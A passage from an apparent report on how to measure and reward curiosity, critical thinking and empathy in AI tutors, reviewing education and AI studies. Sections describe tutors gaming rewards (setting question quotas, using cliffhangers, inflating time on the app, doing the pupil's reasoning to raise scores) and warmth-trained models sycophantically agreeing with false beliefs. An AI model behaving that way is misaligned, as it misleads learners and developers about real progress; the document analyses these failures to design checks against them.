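| Adding fractions | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Long division | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The algorithm will mostly choose fractions, because the pupil has little left to learn about adding whole numbers and is making no progress with long division. It also tries the other topics now and then, in case her rate of progress has changed. For example, she may start to improve at long division once she is better at multiplication.

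The estimate is noisy. With 20 attempts in each window, the standard error of the figure for fractions is about 0.15, which is half the estimated progress. With four attempts it would be about 0.34. With a short window, the tutor reacts quickly but often treats luck as progress, and with a long one it keeps setting exercises after the learner has stopped improving. Hints can inflate the progress estimate just as they inflate a mastery estimate, so both windows should contain only unaided answers.

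Clement and colleagues tested their approach with 400 children aged 7 and 8 from 11 schools, who used a tablet application to learn to break numbers into parts by handling money. According to Abdelghani and colleagues, Clement found in later doctoral research that students were more motivated when algorithms of this kind chose their lessons than when they followed a fixed sequence. Alaimi and colleagues describe similar results from a program that taught children about asthma, in which the children also learned faster. Both summaries come from Oudeyer's research group, and neither includes the size of the differences.

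Calling this an objective for curiosity assumes that learners want to pursue whatever they are improving at. Some evidence supports this. In a 2021 experiment that Desvaux and colleagues describe, people who could choose their own tasks used their sense of how well they were doing to avoid the easy ones, and the models that best predicted their choices included learning progress. But in the experiment with the videos, the researchers expected the children who learned more to report more intrinsic motivation, and those children did not. The researchers suggest that the activity may have been new and fun enough to please everyone, or that children of this age may be poor judges of their own progress. If the second explanation is right, an algorithm could maximise progress that the child never notices.

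People can also be curious about things on which they make no progress, such as whether there is life on other planets, and a pupil can improve steadily at her times tables while finding them dull. Learning progress is a sensible rule for choosing exercises whether or not it tracks curiosity. *A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems* (2026) has the narrower aim of choosing exercises that maximise skill gain, and uses a related algorithm to do so directly. On a set of past student records, the algorithm achieved larger average gains than two simpler recommendation methods.

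### When the model asks the questions

A tutor can also ask questions that sound curious, such as "What assumption are you making here?", in the hope that learners pick up the habit. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, looked for signs of this in four public collections of conversations. In one of the four, people rather than language models wrote the assistant's replies. They call a question curiosity-oriented if it invites the user to look for reasons, examine an assumption or consider alternatives. "Would you like me to continue?" does not qualify, because it only keeps the conversation going. The researchers call this behaviour "model curiosity" but do not claim that models feel anything.

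They report that 17 to 28 per cent of the questions were curiosity-oriented. The total number of questions includes text that merely contained a question mark, such as dialogue in a story the model was writing. Their counts imply a share of 21 to 39 per cent among questions the assistant actually asked the user.

To see how users responded, Borah and colleagues paired each curiosity-oriented question with another question on the same broad topic from the same family of models. A judge then checked the user's next message for signs of curiosity. In the three collections with real models, users showed curiosity more often after curiosity-oriented questions, by about 10 to 14 percentage points. Their replies were also longer and contained more words such as "why" and "how", though they did not consistently ask more questions.

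The questions may not have caused any of this. Even after the pairing, users who got a curiosity-oriented question had already used more of those words in their previous message, by 0.19 to 0.32 SD. Inquisitive users may prompt a model to ask such questions and then remain inquisitive. Borah and colleagues describe their results as associations. They adjusted for the earlier difference in word use, but they can't adjust for what the transcripts don't record, such as how much a user cared about the topic.

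The association also did not clearly last. In a separate sample, the researchers followed users for five turns. Judged curiosity was lower after curiosity-oriented questions for the first three turns, about equal on the fourth and 1.4 points higher on the fifth. The researchers call the late rise encouraging, but every confidence interval included zero, so the data are also consistent with no effect on any turn.

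They also showed 50 people a user's message with three possible replies: a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question. People most often preferred the direct answer, but more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them want to continue. A tutor trained on users' preferences would therefore tend to learn not to ask such questions. Asking them all the time would be no better, since the raters agreed that the question was useful in only 18 of 93 cases and that it wasn't useful in 39. The participants were adults judging general conversations, and pupils who come to a tutor to learn may be either more or less patient with such questions.

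### How the numbers rise without curiosity

If developers reward a tutor for the number of questions learners ask, the tutor can learn to say, "Ask me two questions before we go on." Every learner then asks two, and the count measures only compliance, as it would have in the experiments where the task fixed how many questions the children wrote. Developers can detect such a quota by dropping the requirement for a random half of the learners and checking whether they keep asking questions. They should also count requests for clarification separately from questions that go beyond the lesson, because confusing explanations increase only the first kind.

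Rewarding a tutor for return visits encourages it to use cliffhangers. It might end a session with "One number breaks this rule, and I'll tell you which tomorrow." By Loewenstein's theory this works, and the learner may be sincerely curious all evening, but a single sentence will satisfy her curiosity. Developers could send half of the learners the answer that night and compare how many in each group come back. They could also check what the other half do after getting the answer the next day. If most of them leave, the tutor has created suspense about one fact but little interest in the subject.

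Time on the app is even easier to inflate. Daily streaks, reminders, slow replies, repeated offers to continue and confusion all add minutes. Borah and colleagues warn against using their work to optimise for longer conversations. Switching off streaks and reminders for a randomly chosen group for a few weeks would show how much of the time depends on them. It also helps to compare minutes on the app with what learners do elsewhere, because a pupil who becomes fascinated by volcanoes may spend less time with the tutor while she reads a book about them.

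Pupils can answer a curiosity questionnaire with what they think adults want to hear. If a tutor praises curiosity in every session, pupils soon learn which answers those are. A rise in scores is stronger evidence of curiosity when the same pupils also choose to explore more.

A tutor that passes these checks should also be tested on what learners pursue without it. Two weeks after the tutoring ends, a school could give pupils a free half-hour and a choice of activities, including further material on the topic. Nobody would mark or praise the choice, and the school would compare these pupils with others randomly assigned to a different tutor. If 10 per cent of the comparison group would choose the topic and a better tutor raises this to 15 per cent, a trial needs almost 700 pupils in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for the test to serve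 as a reward during training, though a large school system could run it once before adopting a tutor. The test would also miss pupils who learned all they wanted to know during the lesson or read more about the topic at home. Tracking what children read at home would catch some of these cases, but many parents would reasonably refuse.

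## Critical thinking: skill, disposition and transfer

A curious learner may still believe the first answer she finds. Critical thinking should lead her to check it, but a correct test answer doesn't show whether she did. She may have rejected a false claim because she weighed the evidence, or because she distrusts most of what her teachers tell her.

### Two definitions

In *The Nature of Critical Thinking* (2011), the philosopher of education Robert Ennis defines critical thinking as "reasonable and reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do" and divides it into abilities and dispositions. The abilities include picking out the reasons in an argument, finding its unstated assumptions and judging whether a source is credible. The dispositions include looking for alternatives and supporting a position only as far as the available information justifies. He offers the list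 as a basis for curricula and scoring rubrics.

The other standard definition comes from a panel of 46 experts working on a project for the American Philosophical Association. They used the Delphi method, answering questions in writing, reading one another's anonymous arguments and revising their answers over several rounds. The resulting report, *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990), defines critical thinking as purposeful, "self-regulatory" judgement. It names six core skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation, which means checking one's own reasoning. One panel member objected that interpretation belongs to communication and that analysis overlaps with reading. This matters for measurement because a good reasoner who reads poorly will score low on a test built on long passages.

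Both definitions cover the inclination to think critically as well as the skill. A literature review by the Center for Assessment (2021) points out that someone may be able to judge whether information is true and still not bother to do so. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found only a moderate correlation between skill and inclination, so a developer can't use a measure of one as a measure of both. Facione's panel also warned against letting the parts of critical thinking that existing tests measure most easily distort the concept.

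### Is it one skill or many?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* describes a controversy over whether critical thinking is general across subjects. The philosopher John McPeck argued in 1981 that thinking is always thinking about something, so nobody can teach it in the abstract. History and chemistry differ in what counts as a good reason. The psychologist Daniel Willingham reached a similar view in 2007 from research on problem solving. People tend to notice the surface of a problem, and they need knowledge and practice to recognise the structure beneath it.

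Suppose a pupil reads that the fish in a lake died the summer after a factory opened. "What else could explain this?" is a good question in any subject, but she needs to know some science to suggest that the water was unusually warm and that warm water holds less oxygen. A tutor could teach her to ask the question every time without making her any better at answering it.

Facione's panel took a middle position, holding that the skills cross subjects but that using them well in a particular context often takes knowledge of that subject. Evidence from teaching seems to fit this view. Zahra and colleagues summarise meta-analyses in which explicit instruction, combined with guided practice in arguing and justifying, produced measurable gains. Those gains carried over to other subjects only when teachers deliberately designed lessons for transfer.

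The dispute affects how a developer should write the objective. If critical thinking is general, one measure can serve every subject, and practice with historical sources should improve a pupil's judgement of health claims. If it depends on knowledge, the developer needs a measure for each subject and should include the relevant knowledge in the objective. In that case, a lack of improvement on a general test would not prove that a history tutor had failed.

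A developer can test whether critical thinking learned in one subject carries over to another. After some weeks of history tutoring, pupils would judge a new historical source and an argument about health, and a random half would also get a page of the medical facts they need. Pupils who had a different tutor would take the same tests. If the history tutor's pupils do better than the others only on the historical source, the gain is specific to history. If they also do better on the health argument, but only when they have the page of facts, they had learned a skill that carries over but lacked the knowledge to use it.

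### Tests and questionnaires

| Instrument | What the learner does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal | Judges inferences, assumptions, deductions, interpretations and arguments | Tells the learner what to look for |
| California Critical Thinking Skills Test | Answers questions on reasoning, some of them in formal logic | May miss the messier reasoning that real situations require |
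| California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory | Rates statements about her own attitudes | Depends on honesty and self-knowledge |
| Performance task | Writes a judgement or recommendation about a realistic case | Takes long to mark, and markers may disagree |

An item in the style of the Watson-Glaser might give the statement "Our school should buy every pupil an AI tutor, because pupils who practise more learn more." The learner then decides whether the speaker has assumed that pupils with an AI tutor would practise more (yes) and that an AI tutor costs less than a human one (no). This tests a real skill, but the question prompts the learner to check for assumptions, which she would have to do unprompted when reading a newspaper.

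The California skills test has detected gains from teaching in some studies, though Zahra and colleagues note that critics consider the reasoning behind its validation circular. Ennis, in *Investigating and Assessing Multiple-Choice Critical Thinking Tests*, advises anyone choosing such a test to take it themselves and check whether they agree with the answer key. This takes a developer an hour and could reveal items on which a thoughtful person would reasonably choose an answer the key marks wrong.

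Researchers usually report the reliability of a questionnaire as Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the answers to its items agree more closely. *Using AI-Generated Feedback to Improve Critical Thinking and Writing Proficiency* (Zhu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.935 for a questionnaire on critical-thinking dispositions given to Chinese sixth-graders. *Fluency Without Evidence* (Zahra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the alpha of a 13-item scale rose from 0.64 to 0.91 over a semester with the same 19 students, so a single alpha from a small group is weak evidence of a scale's reliability. Alpha will also be high if pupils consistently exaggerate their open-mindedness.

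A questionnaire is more convincing if its scores predict what people do. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item scale developed in six studies with 1,341 participants. It measures how far people say they verify what an AI system tells them, try to understand how such systems work, and reflect on the consequences of relying on them. In the last study, participants checked facts with a chatbot, and those with higher scores used more kinds of verification and judged more accurately which claims were true. Most self-report scales have weaker support, but this evidence covers only one kind of task. People who used AI more often also scored higher, so familiarity with chatbots may explain some of the result.

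### Scoring reasoning in a dialogue

Unlike a multiple-choice test, a transcript lets a scorer see whether the learner gives reasons, names assumptions, weighs evidence, or catches an error the tutor made.

Suppose a tutor tells a pupil that a school halved lateness by moving its start from 8 to 9 o'clock, because the share of pupils arriving late then fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The pupil replies, "Correlation isn't causation. We should consider different perspectives and do more research." The tutor asks her to be more specific, and she says, "You're assuming nothing else changed. Did the school start texting parents as well?" The tutor answers that it did not, and that at a nearby school that kept its old hours, lateness fell only from 12 to 11 per cent. "Then the later start probably caused most of the drop," she says, "because the other school hardly changed. But that's only one school."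 She adds that a fall from 12 to 8 is 4 out of 12, which is a third rather than a half.

A simple scheme gives one point for each of the four kinds of reasoning, provided the reasoning is specific to the case. A reply that would read just as well under an unrelated claim scores zero.

| Pupil's reply | Reason given | Assumption named | Evidence weighed | Tutor's error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
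| Correlation and perspectives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Texts to parents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison with the other school | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A third, not half | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reply about correlation and perspectives sounds the most like critical thinking, but it scores zero because it would fit almost any claim in the news and she could have memorised it. A judge whose rubric includes "considers multiple perspectives" might well give it full marks.

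The scorer should also note whether the tutor prompted each reply. The pupil named an assumption after the tutor pressed her to be specific, which is evidence that she has the skill. Nobody asked her to check the arithmetic, so her correction is also some evidence of her disposition.

Counting the errors a pupil catches can mislead, because a pupil who disputes everything will catch them all. A developer could plant ten false claims among ten true ones over several weeks. A pupil who challenges eight of the false claims and seven of the true ones is hardly telling them apart. A pupil who challenges six false claims and one true one is telling them apart much better, though she catches fewer errors. The tutor would have to correct every planted error before the lesson ends, and some teachers will reasonably refuse to let it mislead pupils at all. Telling pupils in advance that the tutor is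 sometimes wrong is more honest, but it makes them more alert than they would be elsewhere.

*Fluency Without Evidence* shows how much a measure depends on how its categories are defined. One of its researchers sorted students' messages to an AI tutor by how they responded to the tutor's last message, for example by answering, revising a claim or challenging the tutor. Messages in which students said they were confused could count as challenges, so the number of challenges does not measure how many errors students caught. The researchers also searched 529 messages for phrases such as "I think" and found an explicit statement of the student's own position in about a quarter. A program can count such phrases in seconds, but some students may have only added "I think" to a sentence the tutor had just supplied.

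A tutor rewarded for this kind of score can raise it by doing the critical thinking itself. If it asks, "Doesn't that assume nothing else changed?", the pupil only has to say yes. A scorer should therefore credit only what the pupil contributes. Macina and colleagues found that the tutor asked for justification more often under a learning-gain reward, but this doesn't show that any learner reasons better. To test that, a school could have pupils judge a mixture of sound and faulty arguments without the tutor, and not tell them how many are faulty.

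### Three attempts to teach it with AI

In the study by Zahra, He and colleagues, 14 American undergraduates used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner" in a one-semester statistics course. They had to think about a problem themselves, discuss it with ChatGPT, then report what had changed in their thinking. On the Watson-Glaser, their average percentile went from 44 to 37 for drawing conclusions, stayed at 36 for evaluating arguments and went from 33 to 37 for recognising assumptions. None of these changes was statistically significant. The students' ratings of their own statistics and AI skills rose sharply. The paper counts the higher statistics ratings as a gain in learning, but they may reflect only a gain in confidence.

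Most assignments also gave marks for using ChatGPT well. Even so, 37 per cent of the students' 442 messages described the assignment and 22 per cent requested general improvements. Fewer than 12 per cent contained the conceptual questions that the researchers classed as higher-order thinking.

*Fluency Without Evidence* describes a second pilot, in two graduate courses, with an AI tutor that was supposed to reply only with questions. Among 19 students, the average score on the 13-item scale rose from 55.2 to 57.1 out of 65, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.7 to 4.6 for the change. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.67 SD or more, and the students started near the top of the scale. The paper reports this result under the heading of demonstrated performance, although students rate themselves on the scale. Neither pilot had a comparison group, and both were too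 small to show whether the approach works.

Zhu and colleagues studied a larger sample, 260 sixth-graders in China, who wrote essays for three months and got comments from an AI system on the essays' logic and one-sidedness. The students' total score for critical-thinking dispositions hardly changed (0.05 SD). Of the seven subscales, truth-seeking and self-confidence rose, cognitive maturity fell, and the other four did not change significantly.

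The researchers interpret the fall in maturity as progress, because the feedback may have corrected pupils' inflated opinions of themselves. That could be true, but if rises and falls both count as progress, neither can be evidence against the system. With seven subscales, one change as large as the fall in maturity could easily be chance. The rise in truth-seeking is too large to be easily explained by chance, but without a control group it is unclear whether the feedback, ordinary lessons or three months of growing up produced it.

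### The Bocconi trial

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment at Bocconi University in Milan in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 13 classes with 1,053 first-year students to one of four conditions: training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), both, or neither. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

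The training was a short game with 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain the mechanism behind each effect, and say when a claim would be false. The other students played a version with no lessons or feedback. Everyone then had to recommend, in about 180 words, how the university could make its alumni more aware of its branded merchandise and more likely to buy it.

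Twenty master's students scored the recommendations from 1 to 5 on a marketing rubric, with three students scoring each one. Separately, GPT-5 scored the reasoning in each text from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged 30 scores per text. If GPT-5 consistently mistakes certain phrases for reasoning, averaging will not remove the error. The table shows the approximate effect of each treatment on its own.

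| Outcome | Training in causal reasoning | Access to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining mechanisms | +0.55 SD | No clear effect |
| Saying when a claim would fail | +0.85 SD | No clear effect |
| Coherent logic | +0.15 SD | +0.45 SD |
| Difference from other students' ideas | Increased | No clear effect |
| Marketing score (1 to 5) | No effect or slightly negative | +0.86 points |

ChatGPT raised students' marks, and the training changed how they argued. Students who had both got both benefits, and their logic was more coherent than the two separate effects would predict. Students trained on city policy also applied the training to merchandise, which is some evidence for a general skill. However, they did so minutes later, and the instructions reminded them to use the training.

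The effect of 0.85 SD looks less impressive as a gain of about 0.9 points on the rubric's five-point scale. A text that says "This strategy will increase sales" scores 1 on saying when a claim would fail, and one that says "Results may vary" scores 2. The average gain was therefore smaller than the difference between those two examples, even though "Results may vary" only sounds critical. Some students surely did better than this, but we can't tell from the average how many learned to think about when a claim would fail and how many just learned to add a cautious sentence.

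The marketing rubric favoured conventional answers. Among otherwise similar texts, those that explained mechanisms or stated conditions got slightly lower marks, as did those whose ideas differed most from other students'. Training a tutor to raise these marks would therefore have rewarded it for discouraging the reasoning that the game taught. The trial's public registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Asirvatham, 2025), lists the marketing score as the primary outcome and the reasoning scores as secondary, so a reader who looked only at the primary outcome would conclude that the training had failed.

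The markers often disagreed. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.54 overall but only 0.28 for students with neither treatment. Asirvatham and colleagues suggest that texts written with ChatGPT are easier to judge because they resemble expert advice. The correlation may also have been lower for the unaided answers because nearly all of them deserved similar marks, as with some items in Google's rubric.

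Asirvatham and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that students keep using a skill when they could hand the task to ChatGPT. But a student who has just learned that good answers state the conditions under which they hold could ask ChatGPT to add some, and the text would score the same. The researchers acknowledge that they did not trace how students produced their answers. They also say they cannot tell whether students with ChatGPT learned anything they would retain, since nobody took an unaided test afterwards. Each experimental condition had only three or four classes, so a good teacher or a lively class could have influenced the results.

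### Does using AI weaken critical thinking?

The best-known evidence that using AI can reduce critical thinking comes from a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. According to the summary by Zahra, He and colleagues, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Workers also said they had shifted from producing material to checking and combining what the AI produced. The survey relied on people's reports of their own effort and did not test whether they could still reason well without AI. People who care less about a task may also both trust AI more and think less, which could explain the link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking.

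*ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) describes an experiment, which rules out that last explanation. After a writing task, participants who had used ChatGPT rated their mental engagement at 2.95 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.19 for those who had not. The difference is large, even with only 40 participants. But people who let ChatGPT do part of a task will truthfully report thinking less about it. Whether they get worse at thinking depends on what happens over months, and on whether they spend the effort they saved on something else.

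Studies with unaided tests give a more mixed picture. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto with ChatGPT, with ChatGPT and advice on how to learn from it, or with only a web browser. On an exam without AI, neither ChatGPT group differed significantly from the browser group (0.04 SD higher without the advice and 0.12 SD lower with it), although both had attempted fewer practice questions. These results concern half an hour of language learning and are not evidence about critical thinking.

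The economist Germán Reyes reports an experiment that comes closer, because its 210 undergraduates wrote analytical essays. In the first session, students who could use AI wrote essays of about the same quality as the others. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the essays of those who had used it were better in style and relevance. The gains were larger among students who had asked AI to explain ideas. Students who had AI write text for them produced better essays at first, but this improvement disappeared when they had to work alone. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more motivated. Style and relevance are also not the same as good reasoning, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any use of AI makes students think worse.

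There is fair evidence that people put less thought into a task when AI helps with it, but very little evidence on how this affects their ability to reason without it. A direct test would randomly assign students to work with or without an AI tutor for several months, then have them all judge unfamiliar arguments on their own. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD, it would need almost 400 students in each group, and more if it randomised whole classes instead of individual students, as the Bocconi trial did.

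## Empathy: the tutor's conduct and the learner's own capacity

Pupils can become discouraged when a tutor keeps questioning their reasoning, and a good teacher notices this and responds. Most people would call that empathy, but for a developer the word covers three different targets.

| Target | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Do the tutor's messages convey understanding and care? | A rubric or classifier applied to the transcript |
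| Accuracy | Does the tutor judge correctly what the learner feels? | Comparison with the learner's own report or with trained observers |
| The learner's own empathy | Does the learner get better at understanding other people and caring about them? | A questionnaire and a behavioural test, without the tutor |

A tutor can meet one of the three targets and miss another. If it writes "That sounds really frustrating" to a pupil who is enjoying a hard puzzle, it expresses warmth but has misread the pupil. A tutor that offers an easier problem just as a pupil starts to despair has understood her well, even if it writes nothing sympathetic. Developers usually encode expression, which is the easiest of the three to score.

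### Scoring what the tutor writes

In 2020 Ashish Sharma and colleagues published a scheme for scoring empathy in online mental-health support between peers. Each reply is scored 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on three elements. They then trained a classifier on about 10,000 labelled pairs of posts and replies. The same scheme could be used to score a tutor's reply to a pupil who writes, "I've read this chapter three times and none of it goes in."

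| Element | Weak reply | Strong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "It'll be fine." | "I feel sad that this has been so hard for you." |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel." | "It must be discouraging to reread it and remember nothing." |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you worried about Friday's test?" |

The scheme suits human helpers better than AI tutors, because a reply gets full marks for emotional reaction only if the writer states a feeling of their own.

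Researchers now often ask people or general-purpose language models to compare whole conversations. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired a human tutor's conversation with an AI tutor's for each of 210 mathematics word problems. Five people from a group of 35 with teaching experience judged each pair. They read the first five turns of each conversation and picked the more empathetic tutor, without knowing that any tutor was a machine.

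Eighty per cent of the raters preferred the AI tutor more often than the human ones, but on average it won by only 0.65 votes out of five, equivalent to a split of about 57 to 43 per cent if there had been no ties. The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.25, though this was higher than for the other three qualities they judged.

The human tutors were also at a disadvantage because they made typing errors and had little reason to comfort a student that was a language model. The lack of a real learner also limits what we can conclude from the ratings, since nobody could check whether either tutor had judged a feeling correctly or made anyone feel better.

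Three language models compared the same pairs and overwhelmingly favoured the AI tutor, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human scores. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that models are biased towards model-written text. A developer who trains a tutor on these models' empathy scores may therefore be training it towards something that teachers hardly recognise as empathy.

Training a tutor to be more empathetic may also bring little improvement. When Chang and colleagues trained their mathematics tutor with rewards for eight qualities, including emotional support, its score for emotional support rose from an already high 90.7 to 93.3, while its score for prompting students to reflect on their own thinking rose from 37.0 to 82.6.

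### Reading what the learner feels

Researchers were trying to detect learners' feelings long before tutors could write sympathetic replies. In 2008 Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and colleagues, who worked on AutoTutor, reported how well a program could recognise learners' states from features of the conversation alone. It was right at most 42 per cent of the time when choosing between boredom, confusion, frustration, absorption in the task and a neutral state, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Telling a single state from neutral was easier. The program was right up to 69 per cent of the time for boredom, 68 per cent for confusion and 78 per cent for frustration, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

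A frustration detector with an error rate of 22 per cent can raise more false alarms than correct ones, because learners are usually not frustrated. Suppose a learner is frustrated in 5 per cent of her turns, and the detector is wrong 22 per cent of the time whether she is frustrated or not. In 1,000 turns, it will catch 39 of the 50 frustrated ones and raise 209 false alarms. About five out of six sympathetic messages would be sent when she did not need them.

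It is also unclear whose ratings the detector should match. In the AutoTutor study, the learners, their peers and two trained judges rated the learners' feelings from recordings. The trained judges were the most reliable, and the program matched their ratings better than it matched the learners' own. A learner presumably knows things about her feelings that no observer can see, but she may forget them or be embarrassed to report them.

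Language models can use the meaning of what a learner writes, which should help when she writes "I give up" but much less when she writes "ok". Adak and colleagues think states such as confusion and frustration may be more useful than mastery for adapting a tutor, but also harder to infer and to track steadily. A tutor can avoid much of the problem by asking, "Would you like a hint or another minute?" The answer shows what help the learner wants, though not necessarily her mood, and a developer can use the answers to check the tutor's guesses.

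### Whether learners become more empathetic

The usual questionnaire for a person's own empathy is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis introduced in the early 1980s. It has 28 statements, seven for each of four scales. The scales measure perspective-taking (the tendency to see things from other people's point of view), empathic concern (sympathy for people in trouble), fantasy (the tendency to identify with characters in stories), and personal distress (one's own discomfort when others suffer).

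The sum of the four would be a poor objective, since a pupil who feels overwhelmed by other people's troubles may turn away from them. A literature tutor might reasonably aim at perspective-taking alone. But pupils may give the answers adults want to hear, as with questionnaires on curiosity.

Behavioural tests avoid some of these problems. In an empathic-accuracy task, people watch a video of someone describing an event and estimate how the speaker felt from moment to moment. Researchers then compare these estimates with the speaker's own ratings. The task measures understanding but not care, and a pupil who reads people well can use the skill to tease them. A school could add an ungraded test of conduct, such as asking pupils to reply to a message from a lonely newcomer.

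The trials of AI in Taipei, Milan and Nottingham did not measure learners' empathy for others, but some relevant evidence comes from mental-health support. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 300 volunteers wrote replies to people seeking support. Half the volunteers could get suggestions from an AI system, and the researchers' own classifier rated their replies 19.6 per cent more empathetic than the other group's. Because the suggestions were available throughout, the trial does not show whether the volunteers themselves became more empathetic. Testing that would mean taking the suggestions away and comparing the groups again some weeks later.

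### Learning, persistence or only liking

Supportive wording could help people learn, keep them working longer, or just make them like the tutor. One version of AutoTutor responded with encouragement to signs of boredom, confusion and frustration. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from it than from the ordinary version, but only in the second of two sessions. Students who knew more did not benefit.

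*Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing* (Worden and Heffernan, 2026) summarises a more recent trial in which GPT-4o commented on short written answers in mathematics. Eleven teachers and 322 students took part. At different times, students received feedback that was short, long, affective (addressing their feelings) or generated by a model trained on teachers' comments. Only the affective feedback helped students both on the next problem and on later problems that required some transfer. This surprised the researchers, because students are generally thought to ignore emotional support on learning platforms.

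Affective feedback may have done better because it gave away less of the answer, rather than because it was kind. Worden and Heffernan say that the other styles of feedback helped little and sometimes did harm because they gave away too much and left students less to work out. Their summary also gives no effect sizes, so the result justifies another trial but does not yet justify rewarding emotional language.

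A cleaner experiment would give every student the same hint and add one supportive sentence for a random half. Researchers could then measure how many students try again, how many solve a similar problem alone and how many like the tutor. If the sentence raised the share who try again from 60 to 65 per cent, a trial would need almost 1,500 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size is feasible on a large homework platform.

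How much students like feedback needs to be measured separately from how much they learn, because the two can vary independently. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) tested six elements of AI-written feedback on 321 students. The elements that helped students improve their work were broadly the same for everyone, while the feedback they preferred varied with their personality.

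The effect of supportive words also depends on who students think wrote them. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), 27 programming students worked by text with two tutors, one labelled human and the other AI. The same person played both and, from the eleventh student onwards, did not know which label the student had seen. The median score for feeling connected to the tutor was 19 out of 24 for the "human" and 16 for the "AI". The median for feeling competent was 10 out of 12 for both.

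The difference in connection was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing four outcomes. The interviews were still consistent with that difference, as eleven students doubted that an AI could offer real care or connection. Vu and colleagues also describe earlier research in which some students discounted praise from a computer because they assumed it praised everybody. However, some students in their own study felt more anxious about making mistakes in front of a person. The study did not measure learning.

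### Warmth and accuracy

Rewarding warmth can make a model more likely to agree with mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models on real chatbot conversations in which the chatbots' replies had been rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. They then compared each model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

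The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added on average.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and a sign of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and a sign of emotion | 12.1 |

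(The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for a plain question.)

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them gently, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users' mistakes sycophancy.

Retraining can itself damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused most of the damage. Apart from one drop by the smallest model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. A developer who checked a warm tutor only on such tests would miss the problem.

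Instructions can have a similar effect. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested two models that were only told to be warm. When users stated wrong beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other, though less consistently than after training. This matters for schools, which are much more likely to write a prompt than to train a model.

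Tutors often work with discouraged pupils who have given a wrong answer, a situation that combines the two conditions under which the warm models did worst. But the experiments used single factual questions and models from 2024, so the figures may not carry over to a current tutor in a long conversation. The researchers' definition of warm language also included validating the user, which is close to agreeing. Training a tutor to acknowledge a feeling and correct the mistake in the same message might do less harm. A developer can test this by giving the tutor the same wrong answers with and without a line such as "I'm really down about this" and counting how often it accepts them.

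### Easy praise, less difficulty and attachment

A tutor that praises wrong work is being sycophantic. A useful check is whether its praise varies with the quality of the work. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026), a teacher's comments included praise 209 times for high-performing students and 91 times for low-performing ones. The counts for pointing out mistakes were much closer, at 64 and 48. If a tutor praises both groups equally, students can't tell from the praise how good their work is. But weaker students may need more encouragement, so the tutor should look for something specific and true to praise, such as a sensible first step.

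A tutor rewarded for making learners feel better can also remove difficulties that would have helped them. D'Mello and Graesser argued that confusion keeps learners engaged if they resolve it, and turns into frustration and then boredom if they don't. A tutor that treats every sign of confusion as distress will step in too early. Developers can detect this by checking whether learners who complain get easier problems than equally able learners who don't, and whether they then do worse without the tutor.

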